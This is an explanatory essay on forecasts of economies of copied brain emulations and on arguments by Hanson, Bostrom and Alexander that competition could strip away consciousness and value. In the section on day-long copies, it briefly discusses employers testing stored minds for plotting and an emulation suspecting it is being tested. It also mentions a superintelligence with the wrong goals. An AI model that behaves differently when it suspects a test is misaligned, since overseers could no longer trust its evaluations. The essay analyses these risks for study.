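# Economies of copied brain emulations as a catastrophe in writing on AI risk

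## Brain emulations and the idea of a workforce made of copies

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but since the 1990s a few economists and philosophers have tried to work out what ems would do to the world economy. Most of what they expect follows from ems being software, which makes them cheap to copy once one exists. In the best-known forecast, ems soon do nearly all the world's work, compete with one another for it, and earn little more than the cost of the computers they run on.

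That forecast comes from the economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, who thinks being an em would seem good to most ems. His world would hold far more thinking beings than ours, each with the memories and habits of some human being. Other writers nonetheless count such a world, or what it might lead to, as a disaster comparable to human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described a possible end point, a society richer and cleverer than any today and full of intricate machinery, in which no being remains whose welfare matters morally. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review: Age of Em*, saw Hanson's economy as an early stage on the way to something similar.

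### What an emulation is

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes the simplest form of the method for making a brain emulation, using the older word "upload". Researchers first learn how small parts of the brain (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) behave, well enough to predict how each part's state changes when its neighbours act on it. They then take one person's brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and simulate all the parts together on a computer. If the model of each part is good enough, the simulation should respond to a given input much as the original brain would.

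A brain could be emulated without anyone understanding how it produces thought as a whole. Hanson compared emulation to porting a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. He therefore thought emulation might arrive before people could design intelligent software directly.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail, and calls a model that only matches the brain's outputs a "simulation". Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style convincingly, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent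 one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. In 1994, Hanson left open whether an emulation would feel anything, but noted that it would act as if it did and that many people would therefore believe it.

Ems would resemble the people they came from in most respects. Alexander picked out three differences that matter for the economy.

An em has no natural body, so it never needs food or falls ill, and it can live in virtual surroundings as luxurious as anyone wants to make them. Hanson expected that an em would probably go mad without some contact with the world, but he thought that even crude eyes and fingers might be enough for work such as writing novels or doing mathematics.

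An em can run faster or slower than a human brain. The typical em in *The Age of Em*, a "kilo-em", thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, so it lives through a subjective year in under nine hours. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times it. A subjective hour would therefore cost about the same at any speed, and an em short of money could make its savings last longer by slowing down.

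Anyone with spare hardware and access to the file can copy an em. The copy starts with the same memories and skills as the original and diverges only as their experiences differ. The argument relies mostly on this ability to copy workers. A human worker takes about two decades to raise and train, whereas a copied em is ready at once, so the number of workers could grow as fast as factories could make computers to run them.

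### Hanson's forecast

In Alexander's illustration, a company that needs a thousand programmers finds one who is very clever and very hard-working, and copies her a thousand times. Hanson expects employers everywhere to do the same, so that copies of a tiny number of people fill most jobs. He calls all the copies of one person a "clan", and expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. Their members would be about as exceptional, by present standards, as Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. They would work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, and most would have a subjective age of fifty or more, near their peak productivity.

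Because an employer can always run another copy, pay falls close to the cost of the hardware. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's computer and the utilities that support it. That cost is an em's subsistence wage, just enough to stay alive. This poverty would be unusual, since ems need not go hungry or suffer pain, and their virtual homes could be splendid.

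Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, do most of the work in this economy. An em makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires when the day's task is done. Alexander illustrates the advantage with a surgeon. Ems presumably need sleep, because human brains do. But if the surgeon's cases do not carry over from one day to the next, the hospital can let the em sleep well once, save a copy, and start that rested copy afresh each time the previous one tires. Hanson expects many spur tasks to last about an hour, based on research on mental fatigue which found that people's performance declines by about 0.1% a minute, so they need a break every hour or two. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learned is lost. He also expects ems to see the end of a spur as something less than death, more like a part of their life that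 they choose not to remember.

The whole economy would grow faster than it ever has. Today it doubles about every fifteen years, and its growth is limited partly by the supply of skilled people. Making workers in factories as fast as machines would remove that limit. Hanson estimated that the economy would then double every few weeks, based partly on how long present-day factories need to produce their own mass in machines of similar quality. That takes about one to three months, and he expects further innovation to shorten it. He also drew on the historical record, in which farming economies grew faster than foraging ones and industrial economies faster still. An economy that doubled every three weeks would grow more than a hundred-thousandfold in a year.

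The same record suggested to him that the em era would last only a year or two by the calendar. For a kilo-em, that is one or two thousand years of experience, long enough for a civilisation to have its own history. Biological humans would live through the era on its margins. They could no longer earn wages, but the value of any property they owned would multiply along with the economy.

### Emulation before artificial intelligence

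All of this depends on uploads coming first, a condition Hanson stated in the title of his 1994 essay. If engineers could already write software as capable as a person, employers would have little reason to hire copies of human minds. *The Age of Em* assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability, which leaves a period, long at least for the ems, when em labour is in demand. It also assumes that nobody can redesign an em's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review: The Age of Em* pointed out that both assumptions rest on the idea that human-level intelligence is very hard to understand.

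Hanson based his expectation of slow AI progress on an informal poll, which he described in a talk on *The Age of Em*. He had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability they had seen covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the full distance would take two to four centuries. Alexander thought this argument was weak. Published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers generally gave estimates under fifty years, but Hanson had set them aside in favour of conversations. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had also not asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning would be ready. Alexander added that engineers usually build a working device before they understand its biological counterpart, as the makers of the first cars did by studying combustion rather than trying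 to copy muscle.

Events so far support Alexander. The largest whole-brain wiring diagram completed to date, announced in the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly. A human brain has some 86 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues found that only about a cubic millimetre of human cortex had been mapped in comparable detail, and a Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain still has five years of data collection ahead, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Meanwhile, machine learning has already produced highly capable AI without a scanned brain. Hanson's scenario needed emulations to come first, which now looks very unlikely.

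In a passage that Anders Sandberg quotes in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures where his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% of all futures. Sandberg, who has worked on the feasibility of emulation, thought the core economic argument was stronger than the rest. He argued that if capital can be turned almost directly into labour, the economy should grow radically whether the labour consists of ems or of some other AI. That argument does not depend on the forecast's timetable. The argument about what human minds would lose, and whether the loss would be a disaster, requires ems or something much like them.

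### The terms of the dispute

Hanson's economy is Malthusian, meaning that the population grows until average income falls to subsistence. The term comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the means of supporting it. Hanson points out that most humans before the industrial era lived this way, as have almost all animals. Bostrom thinks the last two centuries, which seem to contradict Malthus, are better explained as an interval in which production grew faster than population, partly because humans reproduce slowly and partly because many of them want few children. He wrote that uploads could double their numbers in days.

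It is also a multipolar scenario, in which many powers compete and none can impose rules on all the others. Bostrom calls the opposite case a singleton, a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top. A world government would be one example. The contrast matters because a limit on copying does little good if it binds only some of the competitors, who would then lose ground to the rest. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but he doubts that it would be easy, because it would need a great deal of surveillance.

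An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Bostrom (2009) wrote of events that would "completely and irreversibly destroy humanity's future", which under the second half of the definition could happen while people are still alive. In the 2004 paper, he distinguished disasters that end the human world with a bang, such as an engineered plague, from gradual ones that end it with a whimper. An economy of ems could only be a catastrophe of the gradual kind. It would not require an attack, and economic output might rise throughout.

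### How the argument developed

Hanson published *If Uploads Come First* in 1994 in *Extropy*, a small magazine for enthusiasts of radical technology. The paper already contains much of the later forecast, including the population explosion, the fall in wages and the indifference of successful uploads to having a copy ended. Hanson also advises in it that people accept uploads, and at worst tax them, because total wealth would rise enough to make almost everyone better off.

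In his 2004 paper, Bostrom drew a much darker conclusion from the same technology. He wanted to undermine the confidence that evolution, left to itself, would keep producing things worth having, though he did not predict the worst outcome. Ten years later he returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence*, whose eleventh chapter deals with multipolar outcomes. Two reading-group summaries cover the relevant parts. *Superintelligence 17: Multipolar scenarios* describes the expected fall in wages and growth in population when cheap substitutes for human workers appear quickly in lightly regulated markets. *Superintelligence 18: Life in an algorithmic economy* discusses the workers themselves, digital minds that might live much like slaves and might have been selected to enjoy it.

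In July 2014, partway through reading Bostrom's book, Alexander wrote *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* about a passage on digital agents trapped in Malthusian competition. His 2016 review of *The Age of Em* compared Hanson's forecast with what Alexander called the ascended economy, which keeps growing with no people left in it as workers, owners or consumers. He drew that idea from the philosopher Nick Land. Sandberg, reviewing the same book, noted a connection to Bostrom's 2004 paper and to futures in which whatever gives humanity its value has disappeared.

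## Bostrom's case: minds could survive while what makes life worth living disappears

In a 2004 paper, Bostrom argued against an optimistic view of evolution that he called the "Panglossian view", after Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that everything happens for the best. He discussed ems because they could evolve much faster than people. People who hold the Panglossian view point out that life began as simple replicators without minds, then produced conscious animals and later humans with language and reason, and that in the last few centuries technology has brought billions of people longer and richer lives. They take this as good evidence that evolution, whether of genes, cultures or machines, will go on producing things worth having.

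Bostrom thought the evidence was much weaker than it looks, because the progress may have been luck. Even if life died out before observers evolved on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers on the rest would look back on a long history of progress, just as humans do. They could therefore infer very little from that history about how likely such progress was.

But his main objection was that the trend could stop or reverse. Even if evolution was bound to produce intelligent life, that does not show what will happen to it once technology changes which kinds of beings multiply fastest. Being fitter also does not mean being better. If a plague killed every mammal on Earth, the germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would think this made the outcome good.

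Bostrom set aside wars, asteroid strikes and other sudden disasters to keep the question clear. He also assumed that evolution would keep producing more complex and intelligent things. He then described two ways everything people value could still disappear. He wrote that the paper "will not claim that this is what will happen", and he saw no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition leads to a terrible outcome by default.

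### Minds that outsource their own thinking

One of Bostrom's scenarios, "The Mindless Outsourcers", starts when a few people upload themselves and make many copies. Bostrom thought it safe to assume that some people alive today would do this if they could, and would happily give up leisure or parts of their own thinking if it helped them multiply.

Meanwhile, neuroscience and AI improve until researchers can isolate parts of an emulated mind, which Bostrom calls modules, and connect them to parts of other emulated minds. One module might handle arithmetic, and another might put thoughts into words. Modules from different people may need training before they can work together. Modules built to a common standard need less training and are therefore more productive, which gives everyone a reason to standardise further. Several standards might coexist, with some modules translating between them.

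Ems that want to stay competitive then start renting modules to do their thinking. An em with accounts to do can rent a specialised arithmetic module, so it no longer needs to be able to add up. It can rent a language module that expresses its thoughts better than the em could. Eventually it can rent an executive module, which examines its goals and runs its affairs to achieve them. At that point little remains of the original em beyond a list of goals and some money to spend on them.

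Some ems would rather keep thinking for themselves. Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. People in rich countries can afford such hobbies because most of them earn more than they need. An em on a subsistence wage could not, since every ability it kept for itself would take up hardware that a rented module would use more efficiently. Ems that kept these abilities would gradually be outcompeted and disappear.

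The scenario depends on minds being easy to split into separate modules, and perhaps they are not. Bostrom considered the possibility that an arithmetic module works well only with a particular language module, and that both have to fit a particular executive module. The most efficient unit might then be about the size of a human mind. He noted that economists since Ronald Coase, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), have studied the related question of why companies employ their own staff instead of buying every service from outsiders. Part of the answer is that dealing with outsiders has costs. If buying thoughts from outside were costly enough, whole minds might survive for the same reason that companies do.

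Bostrom saw no compelling reason to be confident that whole minds would win. The human brain evolved under severe constraints. Its parts could not be copied at will, and it could not connect directly to another brain. Software removes both limits and allows designs that neurons could never run. Human-type minds might therefore be the best arrangement for neurons but a poor one for anything else. This is a fair reply to that confidence, but it gives no positive reason to think that whole minds would lose.

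Some of what remained would be simpler than a human mind, such as single modules, and some would be far more complicated, such as vast colonies of modules. Bostrom thought people already have a settled attitude to both. Most people assume that companies and nations, though very complex and made up of people, have no consciousness beyond that of their members, and value them only for what they do for somebody. People close down a company that no longer serves anyone without feeling they have wronged it. Likewise, nobody thinks a surgeon wrongs a piece of brain tissue by removing it to stop a patient's seizures. If something were as complex as a human brain but organised quite differently, Bostrom thought most people would value it for its own sake only if it could have conscious experiences. If none of these things could have conscious experiences, the society would in a sense have no inhabitants.

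Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon, so he does not object to machines taking over from humans. On this view, a future with no biological humans could go very well if the ems were conscious and had good lives. He considers the outsourcers' world worthless because it lacks "even the right kind of machines", the kind whose welfare matters. Pointing out that ems are people too does not answer him, because he agrees that they are and fears that competition would get rid of them.

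### Workers with nothing but work

In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", consciousness survives, but conscious beings stop doing anything for its own sake. Bostrom's examples of what they would give up include humour, love, games, art, friendship, parenting and scientific discovery. Humans enjoy these things because the taste for them was useful to their ancestors, and nothing guarantees it will be useful again. The fittest worker in a future economy might be one who does monotonous work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

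Human desires are already poorly adapted to present conditions. Bostrom pointed out that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would probably do best to donate sperm, and a woman to donate eggs, yet hardly anyone is interested. This mismatch can persist because human evolution is slow. If technology and society stood still for long enough, he expected people to evolve a stronger desire for children, or perhaps an instinctive dislike of contraception. Among ems, who could multiply far faster, the same adjustment might happen quickly.

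Bostrom used the term "eudaemonic agents", from the ancient Greek word for flourishing, for beings that stay conscious and still do some things for their own sake. In both scenarios they lose to competitors who have given up one of these traits. He counted this as a disaster even if some eudaemonic agents survived on a shrinking share of the world's resources, and he thought only a singleton could reliably prevent it. He called a world of drudges radically impoverished but didn't say whether the drudges would be miserable or happy, a question he took up ten years later.

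### Slaves who volunteer

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) discussed the lives of working machines (first edition, pages 166 to 176). He thought biological humans might by then be living in idleness and poverty on savings or state support. The machines' condition would not matter if they were mere machinery, like steam engines, but if they were conscious, there might be so many of them that their welfare was the most important thing about the outcome.

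Bostrom doubted that it would matter much whether these workers were slaves or free employees. A free worker on a subsistence wage would spend all of it on staying alive. A slave would get no wage, but the owner would have to pay the same expenses, so neither worker would have anything left over.

If regulation then raised the pay of free workers above subsistence, Bostrom thought investors would look for ems who were willing to work for the minimum, and copy those instead. With enough selection, and perhaps some changes to the code, they might even get workers who chose to hand any surplus back to their owners, so that raising their pay would only benefit the owners. He called these workers "voluntary slaves".

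Bostrom expected some readers to object that nobody could design a mind to want this. He replied that the story takes place after the arrival of advanced machine intelligence, when engineers have presumably learned to control what their creations want. With ems, they might need to engineer very little, because human characters vary so much that they could rely mostly on selection.

In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, one reader called the idea of workers who donate their wages fanciful and beside the point, since somebody on near-subsistence pay has almost nothing to donate. An employer needs only people who are willing to make copies of themselves that will earn low wages, and if many are willing, finding them takes little selection. Another reader argued that ems would inherit the strong defences against pure self-sacrifice that human brains evolved. Somebody replied that the employer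 might be the em's own clan, in which case giving up wages would be much like helping one's family.

Most of Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the donated wages. His claim that slavery and free labour are equivalent is weaker. It holds for disposable income, but slaves have also suffered because their owners could beat them, sell them and stop them from leaving. Hanson commented under *Superintelligence 18* that most humans in history were poor, but that a typical poor person's life was still not like a slave's. To answer this, Bostrom has to rely again on workers being selected for their motives, because a worker who never wants to leave loses little by having no right to leave.

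More recently, Bostrom and Carl Shulman have treated such willingness with suspicion. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they suggest, very tentatively, that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. They add that consent is not always enough protection, because someone may have engineered it, or one unusually compliant individual may copy itself into an "exploited underclass" to meet employers' demand for such workers.

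### Copies that last a day

Bostrom concluded that emulations' lives would be treated as disposable, because a copy needs no upbringing or training. A company could start copies when it had work for them and end them when the work ran out, to free the hardware. Many workers might live for a single subjective day.

Saving the cost of sleep, which Hanson also stressed, would be another reason to restart ems from the same stored state each morning. Bostrom considered which jobs this would suit. Such an em would forget everything it learned the day before, so it could hardly write a book, but a trained shop assistant might need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. To keep skills improving, employers might let a few ems run for many years with coaches and assessors, then use the best as templates for millions of fresh copies a day. Even a small improvement in a template would be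 worth a lot of money, and every new template would give employers a reason to end the copies of the old one.

Some employers would also want copies to have short lives for security, since a copy that runs for only a day has little time to plot. Before using a stored state, they could test it by starting it repeatedly and tempting it in different ways. They could then predict fairly well how a copy would behave at first, but less well as it gathered experiences of its own. Bostrom cautioned that a clever em might suspect it was being tested.

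Bostrom described how one of these workers might begin the day. The em remembers training for years and graduating top of his class. He also remembers a holiday, a good night's sleep, and a rousing speech with music, and he is eager to start work. He knows he will die that evening, but this does not trouble him much, because employers would not have selected an em who minded.

It is not obvious whether an em dies when its employer stops it. Bostrom hesitated between "kill", which might suggest too much brutality, and "end", which might be a euphemism. When a human dies, the mind stops running and the information in the brain is lost, but an employer might stop an em and keep its file. That may be no worse than sleep if somebody restarts the em later, and more like a permanent coma if nobody does. Like Hanson, Bostrom thought that some ems might see the end of a copy as lost memory rather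 than death, particularly if they identified with their whole clan.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers what would follow if such endings do count as deaths. The minds it describes are psychologically mature, newly created, and able to live for a very long time if someone paid for the hardware. If dying young is a great loss for someone who could have lived long, or unfair when others do live long, these minds would have an especially strong claim to help. If death is bad in itself, rapid replacement causes more of that harm per year of life lived. The em's own calm does not settle whether the ending harms him, since the employer chose him for being calm.

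### Would maximally efficient work be fun?

A short or unfree life might still be pleasant. Bostrom therefore asked how pleasant or unpleasant the average em's experience would be (its hedonic state). He warned readers not to answer by imagining themselves in the em's place. Most people would hate to work all the time and never see their families again, but an em selected for the job could be a very different sort of person.

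How people feel now is slightly better evidence. Bostrom cited the World Values Survey, in which most people call themselves quite happy or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies that ask how often people have recently felt good and bad emotions found similar results, with an average net affect (good feelings minus bad) of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. People in richer countries are modestly happier.

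He offered these figures as a guide to how people feel during working hours, but they measure happiness in general. Bryson and MacKerron (2017), in *Are You Happy While You Work?*, used a phone app that asked people at random moments how they felt and what they were doing. Out of forty activities, paid work ranked below everything except being ill in bed for happiness. In an article for the LSE, they reported that people were 7 to 8% less happy while working than while not working, based on more than a million responses from tens of thousands of people in the UK. Having a job makes people more satisfied with their lives when they look back on them, but the averages that Bostrom quotes include evenings and weekends, which an em might not have.

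Bostrom did not rely much on the figures. An em would work more than a human but would not suffer illness or hunger. More importantly, its owner could adjust its mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, so nobody could tell how an em felt from how it lived. In this kind of economy, investors who want the best return on their workers would choose whatever mood gets the most work done. Whether ems would be happy therefore depends on which mood is most productive in the jobs they do.

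If people in most times, places and occupations have been at least moderately happy, then moderate happiness may help a mind to function, and it might help ems too. Bostrom thought this was a weak reason for hope. Moods that helped hunter-gatherers on the African savanna may not help modified software in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may even have spread mainly because it attracts friends, by making a person seem healthy, well liked and confident about the future, rather than because it helps people get things done. If so, human brains may be happier than is strictly efficient, and an employer who did not need likeable workers could make its ems less happy.

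Bostrom then speculated about which mood employers might prefer. Happy workers might use more energy, or be more inclined to flights of fancy that most employers do not want. A sullen or anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes might get more done in most jobs. He said only that nobody knew this to be false. Research that Bryson and MacKerron mention in their LSE article is some evidence against it, since it suggests that happier working conditions can improve productivity. But that research concerns ordinary humans, who stop work in the evening and whose moods nobody can set, so Bostrom's doubt about extrapolating from humans to ems applies to it as well.

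If the pessimistic guess were right, the result could be far worse than ordinary poverty. Bostrom observed that people seldom make a full effort, and that it sometimes hurts when they do. He asked the reader to imagine running on a steep treadmill, heart pounding, muscles aching, and gasping for air. A timer shows 49 years, 3 months, 20 days, 4 hours, 56 minutes and 12 seconds until the next break, which will also be the runner's death. The passage ends, "You wish you had not been born." A world full of such lives would be bad in itself, apart from the enormous loss of the better world people could have made instead.

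Bostrom then described the opposite case. Free of injury and disease, ems might work in a virtual mountain palace or beside a lagoon, comfortably dressed and well fed, with no draughts or insects. He also thought it perfectly possible that the most productive mood in most jobs would be a joyful eagerness, in which case the age of ems could be close to paradise.

Bostrom's own account of the short-lived worker fits this happier case better than it fits the treadmill. The employer in that account takes care to make the em rested, proud and keen, presumably because keen workers do more, and ends him before he tires. The runner on the treadmill has to keep going for half a century. If copies are as cheap as Bostrom supposes, few employers would want an exhausted worker when they could start a fresh one. This makes exhaustion less likely, at least in jobs that do not need a long memory, but an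 employer could still build anxiety into the stored state that every copy starts from.

Designers could in principle make ems much happier than any human. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments, for example by staying in a fire, but cannot gain nearly as much as quickly from a meal or sex. Natural selection may therefore have favoured pains more intense than any pleasure. Engineered minds need not share this imbalance. But in a competitive economy, owners would pay for such happiness only if it made the workers more productive.

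Since nobody can tell how things would turn out, Bostrom thought it would be very valuable to arrange for somebody or something to be able to step in if they went badly. He also suggested that if life became permanently worse than nothing, those living it should be able to choose death.

He did not say in this passage who would have the power to intervene, which is the difficult part in a world of many competitors. If one em used the escape hatch, other copies in the same state probably would too, and the employer would switch to a template that stayed. That template might stay because its life was better, or only because it was more afraid of dying. Bostrom and Shulman later proposed that people should do their best not to create a mind whose life would probably be wretched, even if it would be glad to exist. This rule does not rely on the worker's choice.

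Bostrom also noted that even if every worker were constantly pleased, the outcome might still be deeply objectionable on other moral grounds, though ethical theories disagree about which ones.

### A Disneyland without children

Bostrom thought that in the longer run the workers might feel nothing. Pleasure and pain are one way of getting a mind to pursue goals, and humans inherited it from other animals. A complex artificial mind might work better with a utility function, an explicit numerical ranking of outcomes, and have nothing that corresponds to enjoyment or suffering. It might even have no conscious experience.

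He expected the ems themselves to bring this closer. Depending on the price of hardware, millions or even trillions of copies of the best researchers might work on improving machine intelligence, some of them thinking far faster than any human. They would look for shortcuts that make emulations cheaper to run, and for entirely artificial designs. This was a large part of why he thought the era of humanlike ems would be brief.

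At this point Bostrom retold the story of the outsourcers with little change, but he stated one condition more carefully. The hobbyists who keep their own abilities eventually lose out if resources flow, on balance, from less efficient participants to more efficient ones. Separate humanlike minds then dissolve into what he called an "algorithmic soup".

Bostrom saw the possibility of unconscious workers most clearly in AI that engineers design from scratch, which could be organised very differently from a human mind. This part of his case therefore doesn't depend on ems, whereas the treadmill requires workers who can suffer.

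Bostrom ends the passage by calling the outsourcers' society, with all its wealth and nobody to benefit, "A Disneyland without children". Later writers took up the phrase. The idea goes back to the 2004 paper, which does not use those words. Bostrom used the image again in an interview that Coda Story published in 2025, while discussing a future in which machines do all the work. He said a theme park might run without any human employees, but it would still need the children to enjoy it.

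The outsourcing story does not by itself show that consciousness would end. Renting an arithmetic module would not make an em less conscious, just as using a calculator does not make a person less conscious. It is unclear when experience would stop as more functions were outsourced, if at all, or whether a colony of modules might have experiences of its own. Bostrom admitted in an endnote that this is hard to say, partly because nobody knows which structures would emerge or which kinds of structure are conscious. He doubted that asking about their moral status instead would help, since the answer may depend on whether they are conscious. Present knowledge therefore cannot rule out the empty society, and he took the possibility seriously because almost everything of value would be at stake.

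### Why evolution need not lead upward

Bostrom objected to the Panglossian view that competition can be trusted to preserve what matters because it produced all of it. He repeated his 2004 objections, raising the imagined share of planets where life fails to 99.9999%, and added that competition's record is worse than this view allows, because humans and animals have suffered enormously. He suspected that people who cherish what evolution has achieved may be judging it by how it looks, when a future that would make a fascinating nature documentary could still be a terrible place to live.

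He also gave a longer list of things that could waste away even if consciousness and pleasure remained, including music, romance, play, conversation, adventure, tradition and spirituality. Some of them have uses that an em economy might not need. Young animals play mainly to learn skills, for example, whereas an em can start work as a trained adult. Others may have evolved as displays of health or status that take effort or resources, and he doubted they would keep that use. How bad the loss would be depends on one's theory of value. Bostrom thought people might find the result abhorrent, worthless or merely impoverished, but in any case nothing like a utopia.

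Bostrom argues the same way about mood, outsourcing, and the survival of art and play: things might go badly, and nobody has shown that they will not. This is enough to answer someone who would leave the future to competition in the belief that it is bound to turn out well. It does not establish how likely the bad outcomes are, and the same uncertainty counts against anyone who is sure they are coming. In 2004, Bostrom also left open what people should do about them now, since a singleton might prevent them and then become a permanent global tyranny.

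Bostrom and Shulman later argued for distrusting unregulated competition wherever it leads, because the outcome would reflect the values of whichever minds multiply fastest in the very short run. Those values would override the wishes of existing governments and voters.

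## Scott Alexander and other rationalist reviewers: competition would edit out everything but work

Bostrom argued that competition might remove whatever makes life worth living. Scott Alexander was much more confident that it would, provided the competing minds could edit themselves and one another. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he was "pretty sure" that competition would then remove everything not directly productive. Alexander was a leading writer among the rationalists, a loose circle of bloggers interested in reasoning and the risks of AI. He took a milder view two years later, and some others in or near that circle who wrote about the same future saw no disaster in it.

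### Minds that can edit themselves

Alexander gave love, family, art and hobbies as examples of what competition would eliminate. An em that spent part of its day on music would lose out to an otherwise identical em that did not, as the hobbyists do in Bostrom's outsourcing story. An em or its employer could delete the em's love of music, which a human cannot simply decide to give up. Rival ems would then have to delete theirs or lose their work.

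The employers in Bostrom's scenario mostly search among existing human characters for the most willing workers. They would still end up with a particular person, who might miss his family or like chess. In Alexander's scenario, editing would let employers keep the person's skill and delete the rest. Alexander's argument is therefore stronger than Bostrom's, but it also requires someone to know which parts of a mind they can remove without making it worse at its work.

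Alexander listed his other assumptions and invited readers to dispute them. He assumed that every agent competes with many others for limited resources, and ultimately for survival, and that this competition may take place in less than a millionth of a second. An agent with any disadvantage that it cannot make up for elsewhere has already lost. Agents calculate exactly which action is most profitable, and can do anything else only while they have a head start, which they will use up or their rivals will copy. Free will would then be a formality, because an agent that chose anything but the most profitable option would die at once. Alexander supposed that a few agents might act on principle during the first million years and then die out.

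If every departure from the most profitable action is fatal, then almost by definition nothing else survives. It is harder to show that any economy would be that strict. One reader objected that even superintelligent agents would have incomplete information, some of it planted by their rivals, so they could not know which action was best. Alexander agreed, but replied that they would still always take the action with the best expected result. Another reader's objection accepted that competition would be fierce, but pointed out that agents with no time to gather information would have to rely on hunches and learned intuition. Their lives might be like playing a difficult game, and no less meaningful than human lives.

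Alexander was also writing about a much longer period than Hanson, whose em era lasts a year or two by the calendar. Hanson could be right about those years and Alexander about what comes long afterwards. Alexander thought many possible futures would end in this kind of competition, though he considered a singleton more likely.

In the rest of the post he looked for a reason to hope, but only half seriously. He warned readers at the top that the post descended into "total crackpottery" and that the second half should have been a science fiction story. He imagined an economy of tiny, extremely fast agents that act almost entirely by reflex. If someone could bring a one-metre ball of it to Earth, scientists would probably describe it with a few general laws, like a strange new material, rather than try to follow each agent.

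Alexander thought that patterns might form in the economy, as they do in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to simple rules. People have found patterns in the game that copy themselves. A self-copying pattern in the economy might evolve and eventually produce creatures with minds, who would take the economy for the laws of physics. No agent would have to give up any profit, because the pattern would be made of agents all doing the most profitable thing.

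A reader asked why competition would not destroy the minds of these new creatures, as it had destroyed those of the agents below them. Alexander replied that the agents would still have limited intelligence and would lack only consciousness. This does not explain why the new creatures would stay conscious, and he accepted that they might fall into the same trap. The new creatures are the children in his title. They might one day appear in Bostrom's empty Disneyland, but they would not descend from humans in any ordinary sense.

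### Why competition has not already done this

Seventeen days later, Alexander published a much longer essay, *Meditations on Moloch*, in which the em economy is one case of a common problem. He took the name from an Allen Ginsberg poem about Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, and used it for competitions in which people can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Once some people give it up, the others have to do the same or drop out. In the end, nobody's relative position has improved, and they have all lost what they gave up.

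One of his examples is an island of rats. The first rats to arrive have plenty of food and spend their time lounging about and making art. Each has a dozen young, and within a few generations the island holds ten thousand rats, the most it can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Its members are slightly more likely to survive, so its share of the population grows in each generation until no rat makes art. Any sect that tries to revive art dies out. This could happen even if every rat liked art.

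Alexander described the same pattern among factory owners who would like to raise wages but would lose business to cheaper rivals, and among countries that all buy weapons and end up no safer. These examples show that the pressure is real but can take much less than everything. By his figures, large countries spend 5 to 30% of their budgets on defence, which leaves most of the money for other things.

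Alexander gave four reasons why competition has not gone further. People now have more resources than they need to survive, so they can spend some on art and philosophy. Hanson calls this period the "dream time", a phrase Alexander adopted. Physical limits also restrain competition, since slaves who get no food or sleep do little work, and a sect that wants to outbreed everyone is limited by the nine months each pregnancy takes. Companies need to attract workers and customers, so they compete partly by giving people what they want. Finally, people can coordinate, for example by setting up a government that punishes rule-breakers.

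Alexander expected technology to weaken all of these protections. Copying would remove the limit on births and use up the spare resources. Once machines did every job better and more cheaply than humans, companies would no longer need human workers, and people without wages could not buy much. He thought the remaining protection, coordination, would be useless against a superintelligence that held most of the power.

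Alexander thought that without an extraordinary effort the process would end in one of two ways. A superintelligent machine might turn everything into some arbitrary product, such as paperclips, because its designers failed to give it the right goals. Or emulated humans who could copy and rewrite themselves might compete until they no longer even wanted art, philosophy, science or love. He called this "Robin Hanson's nightmare", and added that Hanson was wrong not to see it as one. He illustrated it with a poem by Zack Davis about an em that drafts contracts, starts to wonder about other things and dies for it. Like Bostrom, he thought consciousness might be the last thing to be lost. He hoped people would first build a superintelligence that shared their values and could stop the competition.

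Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, had already argued that human nature depends on limits that technology will remove. He compared the future to a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a new dish, and repeated this many times. In the dish, the RNA no longer needed the parts that made a protein coat, and strands without those parts copied themselves faster. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

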